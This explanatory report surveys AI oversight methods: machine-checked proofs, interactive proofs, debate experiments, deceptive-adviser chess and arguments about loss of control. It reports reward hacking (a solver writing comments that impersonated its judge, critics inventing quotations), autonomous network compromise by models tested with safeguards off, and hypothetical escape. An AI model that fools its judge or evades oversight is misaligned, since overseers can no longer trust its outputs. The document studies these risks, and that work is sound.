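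In 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months on it before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to fix it, and the published proof was 129 pages long.

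Claude's proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote it in 11 days, using about six billion tokens, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true, because Lean checked every line and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement that Mathlib gives for the theorem.

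The kernel could contain an error. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, lists the checker among the things people still have to trust, and notes that mathematicians now discuss whether a language model might have exploited a kernel bug. The risk seems manageable because people can examine a small kernel far more thoroughly than a neural network like KataGo's, and can run a proof through several independently written kernels. An adversary would then need an error that all of them share.

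### Questioning an all-powerful prover

Some proofs would be too long for any checker to read. In an interactive proof, an idea from the 1980s, the checker instead questions a prover that has unlimited compute and may give false answers. The checker has limited time and can make random choices.

One simple protocol tells two graphs apart. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A pair of separate triangles has six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, and so does a hexagon, but no relabelling turns one into the other. Trying every relabelling quickly becomes impractical for larger graphs, because 20 points can be relabelled in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

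Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are different. In each round:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random and shows the result to the prover.
2. The prover names the graph that the checker chose.
3. The checker rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs are different, the prover can always find the right answer. If they are the same, shuffling either one produces the same graphs with the same probabilities, so the prover can only guess. Here the adversary can't tell two cases apart, whereas in Xu's test the overseer couldn't.

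A lying prover has to guess correctly in every round, so

chance of fooling the checker in k rounds = (1/2)ᵏ.

Twenty rounds reduce this to slightly less than one in a million. A prover could also make many false claims and hope that one gets through. With m claims and k rounds per claim, its chance of succeeding at least once is at most m/2ᵏ, so the checker can offset a doubling of the claims by adding one round to each. Forty rounds per claim keep the risk below one in a million even after a million false claims.

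Other protocols break down a large claim until the checker can test what remains. Suppose the claim is about the sum of a formula over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many to add up.

For example, when x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of x + 2xy are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 4. A lying prover claims that they add up to 5. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, written as a formula in x. The true answer is 4x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore has to send a false formula, such as 3x + 1, whose values add up to 5.

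The checker then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 and asks the prover to justify the formula at that value of x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the true and false formulas cross at x = 1, so the false formula gives the right value with probability 1/101. Otherwise, the prover must defend another false claim, now with one variable fewer. Once every variable has a value, the checker calculates the original formula itself. With 100 variables, straight lines at every step and random numbers drawn from a trillion possibilities, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 100 in a trillion.

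In 1990 Adi Shamir used this method to prove a much more general theorem about PSPACE, the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. He showed that a checker whose running time is limited in the same way can verify the answer to every problem in PSPACE, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Earlier work had shown that such a checker, questioning one prover, can't verify answers to problems outside PSPACE.

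Deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given Hex position, on a board of any size, is a problem in PSPACE. The theorem IP = PSPACE therefore implies that a checker far too weak to play Hex well could confirm a perfect player's verdict. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and on a large enough board, a real, honest prover couldn't calculate the answers it needs. The theorem also requires an exactly stated problem, and "is this plan safe?" isn't one. AI debate, which extends interactive proofs to two competing provers, is an attempt to handle such questions.

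### The right claim about the right machine

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The person also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof checker can't detect the omission because it only tests the proof against the written specification.

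Software specifications can be long, and people have to write a new one for each program, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agreed on its wording long ago. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI systems have made proofs easy to produce, so the bottleneck is now choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Keles would name the properties that someone has proved about a piece of software instead of calling it "formally verified software".

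Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how a team used Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. A mistake in the statements the team was trusting made one theorem weaker than intended. Claude proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. A dishonest prover could have proved only the weaker version, and the checker would have accepted it.

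A proof about a computer also depends on a model of how the computer behaves. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system. Its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof, written for the proof checker Rocq, has about 1.6 million lines and took 102 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read the proof, but they worked closely on the specifications, and their instructions to Claude were about three times as long as their paper.

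Their main theorem covers what appears on the screen. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of several listed errors. This must hold however the processor cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails and the machine restarts. The kernel has to manage memory, files and interruptions correctly to satisfy the theorem, so a short statement about the screen rules out many bugs.

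A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it does produce output. The theorem doesn't guarantee that programs keep making progress, or that one program can't leak data to another. It also assumes that the hardware model is right, so the verified system could still fail on a real machine if the model is wrong. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor, which they corrected.

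Verifiers can prove properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. They then don't have to trust the compiler, which translates source code into those instructions, or model every programming language separately. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete program running under Linux on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. The models of the processor and of Linux still need checking.

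### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, but these took a few weeks.

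The work started from a set of existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude's task, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), was to prove that the test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

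The proofs apply to 239 test programs, each of which runs one sequence of instructions at a time with a fixed amount of memory. They assume particular models of Linux and of RISC-V, a less common type of processor than x86. They don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the tests never use. They also don't show that the libraries give correct answers, so a program that unpacked a compressed file incorrectly without crashing would pass.

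OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 180 million lines of proofs, with 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with about 180 for xv6, whose theorem covers far more behaviour and several cores running at once. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. In one case it went beyond ruling out crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard.

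Some libraries needed changes before Claude could prove anything about them. Claude could not complete the proofs for some other test programs, but Anthropic published specifications for those too. Where the proofs apply, no amount of compute will let an attacker find a crash within the stated bounds.

### Two models against a simulated network

Whole networks are still much easier to attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI models can get into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run.

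Zero Energy, unlike earlier networks, had no planted route for models to find, and it followed many standard defensive practices. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table includes results on two earlier networks, taken from AISI and from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

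| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
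| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Before April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it couldn't. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would get the same result about one time in twenty. Still, the change within a few months is far too large to be luck.

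The newer model also used less time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. Most importantly, the network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice.

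The effects of other conditions are harder to judge. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models also had no internet access. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. It plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

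### Why proofs about components don't protect a network

An attacker can concentrate on the parts of a network that have no proofs. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker in. The chance that none of them has such a flaw is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If proofs remove every such flaw from 900 components, the chance rises to only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real networks have layers of defence, so an attacker often needs more than one flaw, but proofs about a small share of the software leave most of the risk in place.

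Many security failures also involve no faulty code. A program that lets in anyone with a valid password is working correctly when a thief uses a stolen one. AISI's setup error gave the models access they shouldn't have had, and a proof that no program on the network could crash would not have prevented it. To rule out such failures, someone has to specify who should be able to reach what, and keep it up to date as people and machines come and go. Keles argues that exact definitions of correctness become harder to write as software gets closer to its users.

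Two verified components may be unsafe together. If one program is proven safe only for inputs under 64 megabytes and another sends it something larger, the proof no longer applies. Proofs combine only if each component guarantees everything the next one assumes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich combined proofs this way for the xv6 kernel and several programs running on it, but that system is small and closed, and they could model every instruction in it.

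For now, verification seems most useful for small pieces of software that many others depend on. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, while pursuing other defences that can protect larger systems sooner.

One such piece could be the software that confines an untrusted program. The xv6 theorem covers a sandbox, a restricted mode in which a user can run any program, including an unverified one. Within the model, that program can't corrupt the kernel, and it can change only files that it had open when it started. This holds even if the program was written by an AI system far more capable than the people who built the sandbox. But the program can still print anything on the screen, and the theorem doesn't prevent a person from acting on what they read there.

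## Debate and advice before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions that a proof checker can't handle, such as whether a plan is safe. Two equally strong AI systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and a weaker judge, ultimately a person, decides which wins. Developers would train the systems by having them debate copies of themselves, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

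The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice and Bob are advising the judge on a holiday, and Alice recommends Alaska while Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that each debater thinks strongest, not every argument about either place. Similarly, the best first move in Go depends on an enormous number of possible games, but a novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score.

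### Narrowing an argument to one number

Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge can't count them all. It can only add small numbers and check whether a number is prime, one number at a time.

1. Alice has to split the claim into two halves that add up to seven, and says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob says the count for 8 to 15 is wrong. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
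3. Bob picks 12 to 15. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15.
4. Bob picks 14 and 15. Alice says that 14 isn't prime and 15 is.
5. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice.

If Alice's total is false, at least one of its halves must be false too, so Bob can always pick a false half and catch her in the end. If she tells the truth, he has no false half to pick. Each round halves the range, so checking a claim about all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 100 rounds.

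Irving and colleagues prove a general result by replacing the human judge with a program whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one statement from each side, Alice can win if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts Alice's answer.

Each extra round of debate adds another quantifier, "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially, perfect debaters let the judge decide any question in PSPACE, the same class as interactive proofs.

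The judge may need to read only a small part of the debate, which would save human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem a debate of this kind can decide, the number of places the judge must look grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size.

### When honesty takes more work

Like the theorem about interactive proofs, these results assume unlimited computing power. Alice can make up a number without counting any primes, but Bob has to know how many primes each half contains to pick the false half. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ if n is 200.

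*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first posted in 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest one does exponentially more. They work only for questions that the honest debater could settle with a computation of manageable length. If the debaters disagree about the result of a million steps, they can compare their accounts of the halfway point to find which half they disagree about, then split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The original version of this method required every step to have a fixed outcome, but the paper's protocols also allow steps that involve chance.

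Many arguments aren't computations that anyone can run. Alice might support a false conclusion with a hundred subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater may be able to find out which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If Bob has to attack one subclaim and chooses at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the false one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task to estimating how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together. If there are 100 subclaims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each subclaim then has a 99% chance of being true, but there is no chance that they are all true, so the argument fails. Alice can gain only by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong, which is hard if Alice can't find the false subclaim either.

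To protect honest debaters, the method needs the extra assumption that an honest Alice has an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. Some true claims may have no such argument.

### Judges who cannot see the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debaters who had information that the judge lacked. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked whether each quotation was genuine.

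The experiment also tested consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can question the model.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The strongest language-model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Debate improved with persuasiveness because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations.

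The judges in this experiment lacked only information. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on the quotation checker, because without it the dishonest debater could invent a different story.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the questions were about an article hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma also did better with debate than without help. Judges did better still when they could read the article.

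Debate helped much less on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On these questions, it improved GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's, and made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than they were alone. Stronger debaters raised accuracy a little when the article was hidden from the judge, and hardly at all otherwise.

Debate still had one advantage for an overseer. When a model chose the wrong answer to defend, judges caught the mistake much more often if a second model argued against it.

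### When a critic helps a less skilled judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at judges that lack skill. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which asks for the rule behind a set of coloured grids. A copy of the model then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, which saw the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this setup with one in which only the proposer spoke.

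| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

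The two small changes could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 but was still clearly above zero.

The capability gap doesn't explain which judges improved. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap in solving ability on the same problems, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the Qwen judge improved. Elasky and colleagues found two differences. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised the critic's statement instead. In the sample of its correct verdicts that the team reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

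The scores are macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions and can rise without any improvement in judgment. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the judge guesses at random. A judge who says "correct" 90% of the time scores about 40%, while one who says it half the time scores 50%. A critic could therefore raise scores by about ten points just by making judges less willing to say "correct". Here, the three successful judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones, so greater strictness alone doesn't explain their gains.

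Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so the setup was more like getting a second opinion than facing an adversary. The experiment shows when an honest critic can help, but it provides little evidence about a critic trying to mislead the judge.

### People and models with mistaken beliefs

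*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared humans with weaker AI models as judges of debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half the people began with a false belief about the topic.

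| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

The improvement among people is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debates and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. With a sample that size, the 95% range around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debates probably corrected some false beliefs, but these judges were still far from reliable. Accuracy was higher when Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts by weighted voting, rising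 from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them.

The comparison with AI judges is also uneven, since most of the models knew the answers already and had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by telling some models to hold false beliefs. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% correct before a debate to 8% after it. But a model told to believe something false may stick to it because it is following instructions, which is different from a person failing to see a mistake. Without such instructions, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's large decline were statistically significant among the models in the table.

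Carro and colleagues used the same debaters throughout, so their results don't show whether stronger ones would have helped.

### Why missing facts are easier to supply than missing skill

A simple model accounts for much of this pattern. Let a be the judge's accuracy without help, and let c be the share of debates in which the judge can work out who is right by checking the arguments. If the judge picks a side at random in the rest,

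accuracy with debate = c + (1 − c)/2,

which is higher than a only if c is greater than 2a − 1.

When the judge can't see the story, a is close to 50%, so almost any ability to check arguments is enough. By this formula, the language-model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could settle about 52% of the debates, and the human judges about 76%. A genuine quotation gives the judge a missing fact, and they may need little skill to see what follows from it.

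When the judge already sees everything and is right 85% of the time, debate helps only if the judge can settle more than 70% of the debates. Settling them takes the skill the judge lacks. For example, a judge who can't follow a program may also be unable to tell a real objection to it from a bluff.

A judge that can't check an argument can return to its original opinion instead of guessing. Its accuracy would then be c + (1 − c)a, which is never lower than a. Debate therefore makes a judge worse only if arguments it hasn't checked sway it, as may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4. A weak judge may benefit as much from knowing when to ignore a debate as from being able to follow one.

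This also explains why stronger debaters don't always help. They can find better evidence and present it more clearly, which raises c if the judge can use it. But once the judge's skill is the limit, a better argument may make no difference. Engels and colleagues' Debate contest fits this account, since its results depended on the judge's ability and hardly at all on the debaters'.

### Training systems to win debates

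Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, although training is the main purpose of the proposal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear evidence that such training can make judges more accurate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can stop a model from learning to fool its judge, a form of reward hacking. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on competition-style mathematics problems and earned rewards when the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acting as judge, accepted its answers. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. In the debate version, the model also trained as a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost.

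Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its answers. The judge accepted more and more answers while fewer of them were right. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
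| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

The team also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. The critic then often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge easily believed the critic. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. An extra round can therefore make up for some of the judge's missing skill, at least when the debaters have trained for that round.

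These results depended on limiting critics to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The team thinks that debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 50 answers to each of 28 questions about code, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, then calculated the effect of picking whichever of several answers a weaker judge rated highest. On the code questions, this selection made the answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic largely fixed this. Also selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain, though 28 questions are too few to rule out a small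 one.

### Chess advisers who want the player to lose

Chess can be used to study advice from a stronger party that may be working against the player it advises. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed giving a player an AI adviser, or oracle, much stronger than either player. The oracle's goal is for the player either to win or to lose. The player knows the probability of each goal but not which one the oracle has.

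Suppose friendly advice would raise the player's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and hostile advice would lower it to 5%. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, following all its advice beats ignoring it only if

30p > 45(1 − p),

which means p must be above 60%. Miller and colleagues want p to be low enough that ignoring everything beats following everything. The player can then benefit only by telling good advice from bad. The researchers would look for the value of p at which trained players stop listening altogether. If players could still use an oracle that was friendly only 20% of the time, that would be better news for people who have to consult an AI system they don't trust than if they gave up at 40%.

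A hostile oracle can't recommend obviously terrible moves, because the player would stop listening. It has to suggest moves that look good and fail several moves later, and any strong moves it suggests to build trust may help the player win. A friendly oracle can also struggle to get its best move accepted, because the move may look strange to a weak player and a hostile oracle can give the same reassurances. It may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand.

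The experimenters could have the player choose a move before hearing the oracle's suggestion, to see whether the advice changes anything. Miller and colleagues would also exclude nearly lost positions, where a player has little to lose by trusting anyone. They also suggest having a friendly oracle and a hostile one debate in front of the player. The paper is a proposal and reports no games.

People have since tried a version with human advisers. Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, describes a game on the forum LessWrong in which a player called Alex A, helped by three advisers, faced the engine Komodo 12. Zane was honest, and the other two advisers were trying to make Alex lose. Somebody else had assigned the roles randomly and privately. Following the majority would have been a poor strategy because most of the advisers were deceivers, so Alex had to judge their explanations.

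A second game followed, but two games can show only that the format works. A player who would win 75% of such games still has a one-in-sixteen chance of losing both. Organisers would need about 90 games with deceptive advisers and 90 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a player's win rate from 50% to 30%. The result would also depend on how good the advisers were at chess and at lying.

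Asking for a single move would produce evidence faster than playing whole games. Organisers could choose positions where strong players agree on the best move and weak players don't. Single moves would also better match the situation of an overseer deciding whether to approve one irreversible plan, who has to judge the advice before seeing any results. In a full game, the player can see how an adviser's earlier suggestions turned out.

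## Long-range planning in an unpredictable world

A chess engine can plan twenty moves ahead because only legal moves can change the board. Plans in business, politics or war also depend on accidents and on how large numbers of people react. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that this unpredictability limits what a more intelligent planner can gain by looking further ahead. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much else, but they doubt that AI systems with goals of their own will overpower humanity, a scenario they call loss of control.

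### Short-term helpers against a long-term planner

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits. Examples are designing a bridge, writing a program that meets a specification, and choosing stocks for next week. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Examples are maximising a company's value over ten years and taking over the world.

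Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they think people would lose control only if, in several key areas, no AIs were powerful except those with long-term goals. Otherwise people could use AIs with short-term goals to oppose such a system. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

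An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could then check whether market share grows. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, can be justified only by working through an enormous tree of moves and replies. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy blindly to the end. Barak and Edelman call such strategies "three-dimensional chess" and see little or no evidence that they work outside games. If they are right, an overseer loses very little by rejecting every plan that lacks measurable intermediate steps.

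### Why foresight runs out

Their main example is the weather. Complex models predict it better than simple ones days to weeks ahead, but further ahead every forecast approaches the seasonal average. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or too unpredictable and work on those in between, where effort helps most.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly, so extra skill extends a forecast only a little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches a certain size. Measurements ten times as accurate delay that point by about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), or less than a week. Measurements a thousand times as accurate delay it by about 20 days.

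Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from the Swedish army's tests of cognitive ability. The table shows how far the average man in each occupation scored above the general average.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
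| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

This is weak evidence. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, which suggests that ability does matter. In the Alignment Forum comments on the essay, one reader thought the data supported almost no conclusion, and another cited a study of the same Swedish records in which higher-scoring executives ran larger companies and earned more, though the effect was modest. Edelman agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point. We can also infer little from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

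### Ten steps ahead

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each step works only if the planner foresees it correctly, and one failure ruins the plan. A planner who foresees each step with probability 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the probability for each step rises to 0.95, the plan's chance of success rises to 60%.

| Steps | Success at 0.9 per step | Success at 0.95 per step | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
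|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 24 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 7 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.6 | 220 |

Long plans fail for both planners, as Barak and Edelman would expect. But a modest gain per step nearly doubles the chance of completing ten steps, so the calculation doesn't show that better foresight is useless. The difference between the planners' chances of success is largest at about 13 steps and then shrinks. One forum reader similarly said that two forecasters of unequal ability do about equally well on very easy and very hard questions, and differ most on those in between.

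The ratio keeps growing, however. A company choosing one strategy would care mostly about the difference. The ratio matters more if many AI systems can attempt long plans and failing does them little harm, because the better planners will then account for nearly all the successes. Whether the gap seems to close depends on the measure used, as it does with bounded and unbounded measures of performance.

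The success rate of a long plan also depends on why steps fail. If each step has a 10% risk of an accident that no available information could have revealed, no planner, however intelligent, can complete ten steps more than about 35% of the time. If only 1% of steps fail for that reason and the planner could have foreseen the other failures, the limit is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Barak and Edelman's argument requires most of the remaining error to be truly unpredictable, which fits the weather better than a negotiation or a computer network.

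### Planning without seeing everything

A planner can often correct its course instead of predicting what will happen. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. Suppose the planner notices every failed step and gets one more try at it, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both tries fail, so steps that worked 90% of the time now work 99% of the time. The ten-step plan succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%, and the better planner's chance rises from 60% to 98%.

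Correction therefore makes long plans far more practical, which weakens Barak and Edelman's case, but it also cuts the better planner's lead from 25 percentage points to 7, which strengthens their case. The benefit depends on getting a second chance. An AI system caught trying to escape may not get one, and people who have already lost control may not either.

Barak expected that an AI working alone for long periods would consist of parts that each made progress a person could understand, much as a self-driving car could cross the United States by making many short trips. An overseer could then check each step of that progress. This would catch a mistake in a single step, but an adversary might choose steps that all look reasonable and still lead to an outcome the overseer would not have approved.

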